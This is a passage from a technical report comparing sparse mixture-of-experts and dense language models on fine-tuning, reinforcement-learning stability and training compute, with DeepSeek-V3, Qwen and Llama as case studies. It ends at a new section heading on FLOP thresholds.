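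Fine-tuning helped the sparse model a lot on BoolQ, MNLI and SST-2, where it came within 2 to 6 points of the dense model. It helped a little on StoryCloze and hardly at all on OpenBookQA. Making the sparse model larger did not close the gap. The three sparse models that Meta fine-tuned scored 37.3, 45.4 and 42.2 on HellaSwag, from smallest to largest, while the dense models' scores rose steadily with size, from 50.7 to 90.0.

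Meta's researchers fine-tuned the sparse models the same way as the dense ones. They noted that other approaches, such as updating only the experts or only the other weights, might suit sparse models better, but left testing them to future work.

Other teams saw milder versions of the same problem. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes two studies from 2021 that compared sparse and dense models with the same pretraining perplexity. After fine-tuning, the sparse models did worse on reasoning tasks but better on knowledge tasks. One remedy the review discusses is to use fewer, larger experts, so that the model does more computation on each token.

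### Overfitting, routing and training settings

One plausible cause is overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A sparse model has many more weights to fit to the same examples. *ST-MoE* (2022) tests this with a sparse and a dense model that do roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token, both pretrained on 500 billion tokens. The sparse model has 32 experts in every fourth feed-forward layer.

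The researchers fine-tuned both models on two language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark. CommitmentBank has 250 training examples, while ReCoRD has 138,000. The sparse model reached 100% accuracy on the training examples faster on both tasks. On held-out examples, it scored lower than the dense model on CommitmentBank but several points higher on ReCoRD. This is consistent with the sparse model overfitting the smaller dataset, although the tasks may differ in more than size.

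If overfitting were the whole problem, training fewer weights should help. The *ST-MoE* researchers tried updating different parts of the model:

- Updating everything except the MoE layers worked about as well as updating all the weights.
- Updating only the ordinary feed-forward layers worked slightly better.
- Updating only the MoE layers, which hold about 80% of the weights, did much worse.

The loss on the training examples was also much higher, so overfitting does not explain the last result. The researchers suggest that the MoE layers have too little influence on each token. These layers make up a quarter of the feed-forward layers, and each uses at most two experts per token.

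Overfitting also can't easily explain Meta's results. MNLI has about 393,000 training examples, more than ReCoRD, yet Meta's sparse model trailed the dense one by 5.4 points on it. HellaSwag, with about 40,000 examples, is not very small either, and the sparse model lost 28 points on it.

Changes in routing are another possible cause. Fine-tuning changes both the router and the layers that supply its inputs, so tokens may go to experts that have never learned to process them. Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* by freezing the router while they trained the rest of the model. Freezing it raised the average score by 0.3 points in one sparse model and 0.4 in another, so changes to the router's own weights did little harm. The test does not rule out harm from changes in the router's inputs, because the layers that supply them were still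 being trained.

Training on a narrow task can also send too many tokens to the same few experts. Meta gave each expert room only for its average share of tokens, and any surplus tokens skipped the layer. In *ST-MoE*, fine-tuning worked about equally well when 10 to 15% of tokens skipped the layer, so mild overcrowding is unlikely to have caused losses as large as Meta's. Severe overcrowding could still have caused them, because Meta's limit was so tight.

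Unsuitable training settings are a more plausible cause. In *ST-MoE*, sparse models did best with small batches and high learning rates, while dense models did best with nearly the opposite. The researchers warn that using a dense model's settings for a sparse model can hide its gains from pretraining. Still, their sparse models beat the dense ones at every setting they tried, so the wrong batch size or learning rate did not reproduce anything like the collapse Meta saw.

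Meta's models also had 512 experts per sparse layer, 16 times as many as the *ST-MoE* model. With two experts per token, a fine-tuning batch of 32 examples of 100 tokens each would give each expert an average of about 13 tokens per update in a layer of 512, compared with 200 in a layer of 32. Training on so few tokens makes an expert's updates much noisier. This could explain why Meta's models fared so much worse, but the two teams' models differed in many other ways.

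### Training on many tasks first

Zhou and colleagues found that sparse models mostly did worse than dense models with the same arithmetic per token when fine-tuned on a single task. Sparse models did better than the dense ones after instruction tuning, which trains a model on a wide range of tasks written as instructions. This was true both on new tasks and after further fine-tuning on one task. They used 1,836 tasks and gave sparse models the same number of training examples as T5, a family of dense Google models.

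The next table shows average scores on a mix of exam questions, reasoning problems and other tests. The sparse models use expert-choice routing, in which experts select tokens rather than the reverse. The last column applies Meta's interpolation method to the dense scores. It gives the arithmetic per token a tuned dense model would need to match the tuned sparse one, as a multiple of the sparse model's.

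| GFLOP per token | Dense, before | Dense, after | Sparse, before | Sparse, after | Ratio after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 26.3 | 28.7 | 18.1 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 18.5 | 40.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 25.7 | 42.0 | 17.3 | 46.4 | 2.6 |
| 3.6 | 25.9 | 48.0 | 19.4 | 49.4 | 1.7 |

These ratios are not quite compute multipliers, because the dense and sparse models were pretrained on different text and the table doesn't show for how long. The ratios fall as the models grow, much as in the early scaling results, but not for every kind of router. Switch models, which send each token to one expert, led T5 by 2.9 points at 0.3 GFLOP per token, 1.5 at 1.0 and 2.5 at 13.9.

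Zhou and colleagues emphasise how much more the sparse models gained from tuning, but the comparison is misleading because much of that gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected form. Their largest sparse model improved by 45.2 points, compared with 6.6 for PaLM 62B, a dense Google model that uses nearly three times as much arithmetic per token. Before tuning, however, the sparse models scored almost exactly zero on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, when asked for a direct answer, while dense T5 models scored 27 to 30. Scoring required an exact match, so the sparse models were probably not answering in the expected form.

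The scores after tuning are better evidence. The largest sparse model beat the tuned PaLM 62B by 5.8 points on MMLU and 6.9 on BBH, two benchmarks that were not in the tuning data. The paper claims that the sparse model won on all four groups of tests, but its table gives that model 63.9 on question answering, against 85.3 for PaLM. The 63.9 may be a misprint, since it is hard to reconcile with the overall average. The sparse model also did poorly in languages other than English, which the researchers attribute to tuning it only on English instructions.

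Freezing the experts lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points in this study, whereas it had made little difference in *ST-MoE*. Zhou and colleagues think their models were underfitting, meaning the models still had more to learn from the data. With enough varied data, the experts' extra weights become useful again.

### Fine-tuning recent sparse models

Newer sparse models seem easier to fine-tune. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran over a thousand fine-tuning experiments on four datasets from customers of their employer, Baseten. They used dense Qwen3 and Llama models to fit a rule for choosing the learning rate, then applied it to sparse Qwen3 models that they had not used in the fitting.

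Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active, and 128 experts per layer, of which eight process each token. The researchers trained it on 5,000 examples at a time. All 32 runs that updated every weight improved on the starting model, as did 79 of 80 runs with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead. The LoRA learning-rate rule for dense models gave the best rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size.

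This contradicts the finding in *ST-MoE* that sparse models need different settings. The newer model has experts throughout, and the researchers made only one pass through each dataset, which leaves less opportunity to overfit. Either difference might explain the contradiction. A developer can use a dense model's learning rate on at least one sparse model without ruining it.

O'Neill and colleagues also calculated which size of dense Qwen3 model would reach the same loss after fine-tuning. The median answer for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 8.5 billion parameters, 2.6 times its active size. If the models saw the same number of pretraining tokens, that corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 2.6. For this model and two larger sparse ones, the best simple rule was the geometric mean of active and total parameters:

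dense equivalent ≈ √(active × total)

Under this rule, the dense equivalent divided by the active size is the square root of total over active parameters. This ratio is 3.0 for the 30-billion-parameter model, 3.3 for the model with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters, and 4.9 for the one with 80 billion total and 3.3 billion active. The rule is easy to apply when both sizes are known, but it is based on three models. The largest has a predicted dense equivalent of about 72 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the largest dense model in the study.

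At Qwen3-30B-A3B's activation ratio of 6.25%, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of about 5 at 10²² FLOP with the best granularity, twice the value O'Neill and colleagues measured after fine-tuning. This gap does not show that fine-tuning halved the advantage, because Qwen's models differ from Tian and colleagues' in data and design, and O'Neill and colleagues did not measure a dense equivalent before fine-tuning. They also started from sparse models that had already learned to follow instructions but from dense models that had not, which could bias the result in either direction. They found that lower loss meant better answers within one model and recipe, but not reliably across model families.

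### The same pretraining data and the same fine-tuning

Li and colleagues come closest to the ideal comparison, because they pretrained both sparse and dense models and then fine-tuned them on the same data. They tested their 7-billion-parameter models on 29 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. They again used the dense model that had 1.9 times the sparse model's pretraining compute.

The sparse model with 20% of its parameters active was ahead of the dense model in every benchmark category before fine-tuning and stayed ahead afterwards. Its advantage in pretraining compute, a factor of at least 1.9 by this test, therefore survived fine-tuning. However, the sparse model was also trained on roughly two and a half times as much text.

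The sparser models trailed the dense model in every category before fine-tuning. Afterwards, they overtook it on knowledge and on broad mixed benchmarks but remained clearly behind in mathematics. Li and colleagues infer that mathematical ability depends heavily on pretraining. Before fine-tuning, models with more than 20% of their parameters active did better than the dense model on knowledge but worse on reasoning. After fine-tuning, they were usually slightly behind it.

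Fine-tuning helped some sparse models catch up, the reverse of what happened at Meta. It also changed how the models ranked, in ways that varied by task and sparsity. A multiplier measured before fine-tuning predicts the multiplier afterwards reasonably well for a well-chosen design, but much less well for others.

### Why reinforcement learning can break a sparse model

Modern reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each problem and a checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for those in below-average ones.

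Developers usually split a batch of answers into parts and update the model after each part. By the later updates, the model is no longer the one that wrote the answers, so GRPO weights each token by the ratio

w = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

In a dense model, a small update usually changes token probabilities only slightly. In a sparse model, a small change in the router's scores can swap one expert for another and abruptly shift a token's probability. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after a single update, about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used for the same answer were different. GRPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, but for below-average answers the ratio can still grow without limit. The resulting noise could stop training from converging.

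Rounding errors cause a similar mismatch even when the weights have not changed. Developers generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two do the same arithmetic in slightly different orders. If two experts have nearly equal scores, the programs may choose different ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured this on 2,048 mathematics problems. The two programs disagreed in about 10% of routing decisions, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The gap between the two sets of token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 2.4 times as large as for the dense Qwen3-8B, and tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common.

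### GSPO and routing replay

Zheng and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, first dealt with the problem with routing replay. They recorded which experts the old model had used and made the current model use the same ones when calculating the ratios. This let GRPO converge, but it required extra memory and communication.

They then replaced the ratio for each token with one for the whole answer, in a method they call GSPO. For an answer of n tokens,

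s = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so an abrupt change in one token has little effect. If a single token in a 10,000-token answer becomes ten times as likely, s rises to only 1.0002. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that the same averaging keeps s stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, GSPO trained Qwen3-30B-A3B stably without routing replay and got better results than GRPO did with replay for the same training compute.

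Ma and colleagues also used replay but recorded the routing in the software that generates the answers, which removes the mismatch from rounding as well. The KL divergence fell by half, almost to the dense model's level, while training throughput fell by only about 3%. The table shows the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks for a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, in runs of up to 180 steps.

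| Method | Eight updates per batch | One update per batch |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8, crashed at step 120 | 62.2, crashed at step 60 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | – |
| GRPO with their replay | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| GSPO with their replay | 69.0 | – |

With one update per batch, the model that generated the answers has the same weights as the model being trained, so the mismatch comes from the software alone. GRPO still crashed, but those runs also used a learning rate three times higher. Replay also prevented crashes on software-engineering tasks and in a second sparse model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The differences between the stable methods are less certain than those between stable and crashed runs. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks themselves to pick each run's best checkpoint, which favours runs that last longer.

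Standard tools do not yet fully support reinforcement learning on sparse models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes Qwen3-30B-A3B as incompatible with ordinary GRPO and prone to routing collapse, while a 14-billion-parameter dense model trains without trouble. It nevertheless predicts that the sparse model will end up more capable.

This instability is another reason compute can predict a sparse model's capability less precisely than a dense model's. In the first column, the best GRPO checkpoint came at step 100 and the best GSPO checkpoint at step 125. The two runs started from the same model and had used similar amounts of compute by then, but their scores were 18 points apart.

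### Architecture or recipe?

Meta's sparse models did badly in fine-tuning mainly because of the recipe Meta used. Sparse models are not inherently bad at fine-tuning, since the *ST-MoE* model beat its dense counterpart on SuperGLUE, 86.6 to 84.9, and Li and colleagues' best design kept its lead. Nobody has shown which part of Meta's recipe was at fault. Meta released its models, so a researcher could still find out by fine-tuning them again with the experts frozen, and then with different batch sizes and learning rates.

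The trouble sparse models have with reinforcement learning comes from their architecture, since a dense model has no expert choices that can change. But GSPO and routing replay control the problem with little overhead, so it need not erase a compute advantage of 2x or more.

It is unclear whether that multiplier stays the same after reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues and Ma and colleagues compared training methods on sparse models but did not train a matched dense model the same way. Nakamura and colleagues applied GRPO to models of varying sparsity, and the loss of mathematical ability from having too many experts remained. Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart would make a good test because they had the same pretraining data and ended with nearly equal performance. If both went through the same reinforcement learning with a stable method, any gap that opened between them would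 show how much to adjust the pretraining multiplier for reasoning models.

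## DeepSeek-V3 against dense models of its generation

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, in December 2024. It outscored Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Much of that gap, which people often cite as proof of what sparsity can do, must have other causes, because Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from Alibaba, did about as well as Llama with a fifth of Llama's compute. Comparing sparse and dense models that the same developer trained on the same data gives a better estimate. Those comparisons suggest that sparsity reduced the compute DeepSeek needed by a factor of roughly 4.

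### Counting the compute

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as Willison reports in *deepseek v3*, a post on his software blog. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training compute was 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses the same rule for sparse models.

DeepSeek's GPU time provides an independent check on the compute estimate. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. To perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 330 trillion per second, a third of its 16-bit peak of roughly 990 trillion. Using total instead of active parameters in the formula would raise the estimate to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and require almost 6,000 trillion operations per second from each chip, three times its peak even in 8-bit arithmetic.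 The run therefore could not have used the roughly 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-V3.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Willison puts its training at 30.84 million GPU hours, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, almost the same rate as DeepSeek-V3's. Llama used 11.5 times as many FLOP as DeepSeek-V3 and 11 times as many GPU hours, so DeepSeek-V3 largely avoided the slowdown seen in OLMoE's sparse model. One likely reason is that DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's peak speed.

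The training compute for Qwen2.5-72B is less certain. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens but doesn't state how many of them were used to train each model. If the 72-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them, its training took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The next table lists these figures alongside scores that DeepSeek published for the finished chat versions. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 and AIME are mathematics tests. The Codeforces score is a percentile among human contestants in programming competitions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software.

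| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Sparse | Dense | Dense |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 18 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute relative to DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
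| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Codeforces | 51.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 23.8 | 24.5 |

Training compute puts these three models in the wrong order. The one with the least compute has the highest score on every test.

### Why neither ratio measures sparsity

The two dense models score almost the same across the six tests, with averages of 45.4 for Qwen2.5-72B and 45.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta used 4.9 times as much compute to train Llama. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* also describes its 72-billion-parameter chat model as competitive with Llama's, which is about five times larger. Both models are dense, so sparsity can't explain any of the difference in compute between them. That difference is also part of the gap between Llama and DeepSeek-V3. Llama took 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, which is roughly the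 4.9 times between Llama and Qwen multiplied by the 2.4 times between Qwen and DeepSeek-V3.

The 2.4 figure isn't a compute multiplier either, because the models don't perform equally well. DeepSeek-V3 is 14 points ahead of both rivals on these tests. Some of that lead comes from tuning. According to Willison, DeepSeek used further training after pretraining to transfer reasoning ability from its R1 models to DeepSeek-V3. This should help most in mathematics and programming, where DeepSeek-V3's lead is largest. The compute figure above doesn't include the compute used to build R1.

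Comparing the base models, before any such tuning, avoids this problem. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports scores for DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen base models on the same 15 benchmarks, but does not include the Llama 405B model. EvalPlus combines HumanEval and MBPP with stricter versions of both. BBH is the set of hard reasoning tasks that Zhou and colleagues also used. The last column is the unweighted average of all 15 scores.

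| Base model | Training compute | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MATH | EvalPlus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (dense) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 86.1 | 58.1 | 86.3 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-14B (dense) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 81.1 | 61.0 | 81.1 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 83.6 | 65.5 | 87.4 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 72.6 |

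DeepSeek-V3's lead over Qwen2.5-72B shrinks from 14 points to 1.4. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher on 10 of the 15 benchmarks, but more than half of its total margin comes from two of them, one on predicting a program's output and the other on regional knowledge in many languages. The Qwen Team ran these tests to present its own models, and different prompts could easily shift the average by a point.

Small differences in average score correspond to large differences in compute here. Qwen2.5-32B averages 68.5, and Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model 2.25 times the size, averages only 1.7 points more. If we extend the line through these two models, a dense model would need about 140 billion parameters and 4.7 times DeepSeek-V3's compute to match DeepSeek-V3's average. If DeepSeek-V3's average were off by one point, that compute ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 8.

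The same method gives a much lower figure with newer dense models. DeepSeek-V3's average falls between those of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Interpolating puts its dense equivalent at about 26 billion parameters trained on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, which would take 1.7 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. DeepSeek-V3 is the same in both calculations, so the apparent advantage of sparsity fell by almost two thirds because Alibaba improved its dense recipe over a few months.

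### What else differed

Training data is the most obvious possible explanation for the remaining differences. Meta's mix for Llama 3.1 was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba added the datasets it had built for its specialist mathematics and coding models, along with synthetic text generated by two earlier 72-billion-parameter models. As with Phi-2, the FLOP count excludes the compute used to generate that text. DeepSeek says little about its data beyond calling it diverse and high-quality.

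The models also differed in their ratio of data to size. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, Qwen2.5-72B on 250, and DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter. By Meta's own scaling laws, 405 billion parameters was close to optimal for Llama's budget, so the ratio doesn't explain why Llama did no better than Qwen. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, Llama's size and data should have given it a loss 0.03 lower than Qwen's. Data quality or tuning must have made up the difference on the benchmarks.

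DeepSeek also made two changes that don't involve experts and that a dense model could use. The attention layers compress what they store about earlier tokens into a shorter list of numbers, mainly to save memory when the model runs. During pretraining, the model also learned to predict the token after next as well as the next one, which gives it more to learn from each passage. Willison counts 685 billion parameters instead of 671 billion because he includes the extra module for this prediction. The module also adds a little training compute that the six-operations rule doesn't count.

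The three developers tuned their models differently. Meta kept to a simple procedure based on fine-tuning and preferences between pairs of answers, because it considered more complex reinforcement learning less stable. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on over a million examples, then applied two stages of preference training and reinforcement learning. These choices affect the chat models' scores but not the base models'.

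Other differences affect only cost. Calculating in 8-bit precision makes operations faster and cheaper, but it doesn't reduce their number or make the model more capable. If anything, the coarser rounding makes the model slightly worse. The choice of chip and the software that passes tokens between processors also affect GPU hours and cost. DeepSeek's estimated training cost of $5.6 million reflects all of these savings as well as sparsity, so comparing it with a dense model's cost is even less informative about architecture than comparing FLOP.

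### DeepSeek's own dense model

DeepSeek had made a cleaner comparison a year earlier. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) compares a sparse model of 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, with DeepSeek 7B, a dense model of 6.9 billion. Both trained on 2 trillion tokens from the same corpus. Every layer of the sparse model except the first has 66 small experts. Two are always active, and the router picks six of the other 64 for each token. Counting attention, the sparse model did 40.5% as much arithmetic as the dense one.

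The result is about as close to a tie as such tests allow. The sparse model wins on 11 of 19 benchmarks and loses on eight, and the two averages are less than 0.1 points apart. The individual differences follow the pattern seen in other studies:

| Test | DeepSeek 7B (dense) | DeepSeekMoE 16B (sparse) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 22.2 | 25.5 |
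| HellaSwag | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K | 17.4 | 18.8 |
| HumanEval | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 34.9 | 32.9 |
| MMLU | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 47.2 | 42.5 |

The sparse model is better at recalling facts, slightly better at mathematics and programming, and worse at reading comprehension and multiple-choice exams. *DeepSeekMoE* attributes the exam results to attention, not to the experts. The sparse model has about 0.5 billion attention weights, compared with 2.5 billion in the dense one, and a version of DeepSeek 7B with a reduced form of attention had also scored poorly on such exams. If that is right, a sparse model with more of its compute in attention might have done better on them.

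The sparse model predicts text slightly better, at 0.74 bits per byte on the Pile against 0.75 for the dense model. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, the dense model would need about 1.7 times its compute to close a gap of that size, which would raise the multiplier at equal loss from 2.5 to about 4. But both figures are rounded, so the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a multiplier of 3.5 for this design and budget.

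DeepSeek then fine-tuned both models on the same 1.4 million examples. The average gap across 19 tests was again below 0.1 points, so the multiplier of 2.5 still held after fine-tuning. On individual tests, however, the sparse model's deficit on MMLU narrowed to 2.5 points, it gained a lead of 7 points on MBPP, and it fell almost 8 points behind on DROP.

The same study shows that comparing models from different developers can mislead. DeepSeek also compared its sparse model with Meta's LLaMA2 7B, a dense model trained on the same number of tokens, 2 trillion. The compute ratio is nearly the same as before, but this time the sparse model wins on most benchmarks, and on HumanEval it scores 26.8 to LLaMA2's 14.6. DeepSeek's own dense model scores 26.2, so all but 0.6 points of that 12.2-point lead come from something other than sparsity, most likely the larger share of code in DeepSeek's training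 data.

DeepSeek also began training a sparse model with 145 billion parameters to compare with a dense one of 67 billion. *DeepSeekMoE* reports that in this early trial, after 245 billion tokens, the sparse model performed about as well as the dense one, which used 3.5 times as much compute. That put the sparse model's compute at 28.5% of the dense model's, and the paper says 18.2% might be enough.

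### Alibaba's sparse and dense models

Alibaba has trained sparse and dense models side by side for two generations. For Qwen3, it trained eight models on the same 36 trillion tokens and chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that the sparse base models perform about as well as dense ones with five times as many active parameters.

That claim is based on comparing Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, with its closest dense match, Qwen3-14B. The sparse model scores higher on ten of 15 benchmarks and averages 0.8 points higher overall. It leads by 4 to 5 points on graduate-level science questions and on programming in several languages, but trails by 3 on MATH. The dense model has 4.7 times as many active parameters. Its compute is only about 3.9 times as high when attention over sequences of 4,096 tokens is included,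 because attention adds proportionally more arithmetic to the sparse model.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, should not affect this comparison, because the scores above are for base models and the Qwen3 report describes distillation as part of post-training. Alibaba used it for its smaller Qwen3 models because it gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. It would be a serious problem in a comparison of the finished chat models, because a good deal of their ability came from the larger model they imitated. Both base models did learn from synthetic text written by older Qwen models, but the text was the same for both.

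A stronger reason for caution is that two estimates of Qwen3-30B-A3B's dense equivalent disagree. O'Neill and colleagues measured loss after fine-tuning and found the model equivalent to a dense one with only 8.5 billion parameters, while the base models' benchmark scores suggest 14 billion or slightly more. The estimates use different test data and different versions of the sparse model, so either could be the less representative one.

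The claim also doesn't extend to Alibaba's larger sparse model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. It has 22 billion active parameters, and the largest dense Qwen3 model has only 32 billion, so the family has no dense model with five times as many to test the claim against. The sparse model beats Qwen3-32B by 3.3 points on average. Extending the line through the two largest dense models suggests a multiplier of about 2.7 with attention included, whereas interpolating between the same two models gives 4.6 for the smaller sparse model. Both sparse models use eight of 128 experts and trained on the same amount of text, so the lower multiplier looks like the decline that Clark and colleagues measured. The evidence for a decline is weak, though, because the larger model scores above 85 on five of the 15 benchmarks, where even a big improvement adds few points, and that makes its multiplier come out too low.

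The previous generation includes two more pairs. Alibaba offered the sparse models Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus only as a paid service, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives their sizes and base scores. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Alibaba used scaling laws to choose those sizes so that the sparse models would perform like particular dense ones, including Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B. Their scores were very close to those of the dense models. The table lists these pairs with the others and Tian and colleagues' Ling-mini-beta. The score gap is the sparse model's average minus the dense model's.

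| Sparse model | Dense model | Score gap | Total ÷ active parameters | Dense ÷ sparse active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | +0.2 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | Qwen2.5-72B | −0.2 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-14B | +0.8 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 6.1-billion-parameter model | +1.5 | 21 | 7.2 |

In every pair, the sparse model did at least about as well as a dense model with roughly two to seven times as many active parameters. When measured in compute, the last two ratios fall to about 3.9 and to 5 or 6. The two Qwen2.5 rows are the least certain, because Alibaba hasn't said whether the sparse and dense models were trained on the same number of tokens.

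The ratio tends to be higher for models with more total parameters per active parameter. O'Neill and colleagues' rule sets the multiplier at the square root of total parameters divided by active parameters. It predicts 2.4 for the first row, 2.6 and 2.7 for the Qwen2.5 models, 3.2 for Qwen3 and 4.5 for Ling-mini-beta. These predictions are too high for Qwen2.5 and too low for Qwen3 and Ling-mini-beta, but all are within about 40% of the measured value, which is decent for a rule based on three models and a different kind of test.

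### An estimate for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 18 total parameters for each active one, which makes it nearly as sparse as Ling-mini-beta by this measure. The square-root rule gives a multiplier of 4.3. By that estimate, a dense model of about 160 billion parameters would match DeepSeek-V3 if it trained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens, using 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sparsity would then account for a factor of 4.3 in the 11.5-fold difference in training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and better data, tuning and other changes would account for the remaining factor of 2.7.

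Tian and colleagues' formula gives a very different answer. DeepSeek-V3 runs nine of the 257 experts in each sparse layer, counting the one that is always active. For that ratio, its expert size and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula predicts a multiplier of about 12, almost exactly the ratio between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. This agreement doesn't confirm the formula, because the prediction extrapolates to more than 5,000 times the compute of the largest architecture experiments behind it, and the Llama ratio includes the factor of 4.9 that separates two dense models. If sparsity alone gave a multiplier of 12, a dense model with DeepSeek's data and training methods would have needed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba's dense models came within a point or two of DeepSeek-V3 with a fifth of that compute or less.

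A multiplier of about 4 fits the evidence best, though anything from 2 to 6 is plausible. It would be near 2 if DeepSeek's data and methods were as good as those behind Qwen3, and near 6 if they were no better than those behind Qwen2.5.

A model with fewer active parameters can still take more compute to train. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-235B-A22B beats DeepSeek-V3 on 14 of 15 benchmarks with about two thirds of the active parameters. But Qwen3-235B-A22B was trained on 2.4 times as many tokens, so its training took about 45% more compute.

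### Models released in 2026

Extending these comparisons to 2026 requires published active parameter and training token counts for each sparse model, and a dense model to compare it with. For some important releases, at least one of these is missing. Without Kimi K3's active parameter count, for example, nobody outside Moonshot can calculate its training compute with any confidence.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family comes closer, with a sparse model that has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and a dense model that has 27 billion. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares only the largest internal values the two models produce while processing text. The peak was 14 times lower in the sparse model, and 23 times lower in a similar Qwen3 pair. Since extreme values make it harder to run a model in low precision, sparse models might be cheaper to run for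 a reason unrelated to their FLOP. The study gives no token counts and does not compare the models' capability. If both trained on the same text, their training compute would differ by a factor of up to nine, and their base scores would show whether Alibaba's multiplier has kept growing across generations.

Large dense models are becoming hard to find for such tests. Alibaba's largest dense model shrank from 72 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 to 32 billion in Qwen3. Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 because it expected training to be more stable, but both Llama 4 models tested in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Scout and Maverick, are sparse. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is still the largest dense model in any of these comparisons. Because its data and tuning are more than two years old, comparing a 2026 sparse model with it would mostly measure general progress since then. The alternative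 is to extrapolate from small dense models of the same generation, but doing so made the multiplier for Qwen3-235B-A22B very uncertain.

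## Whether one FLOP threshold treats the two architectures alike

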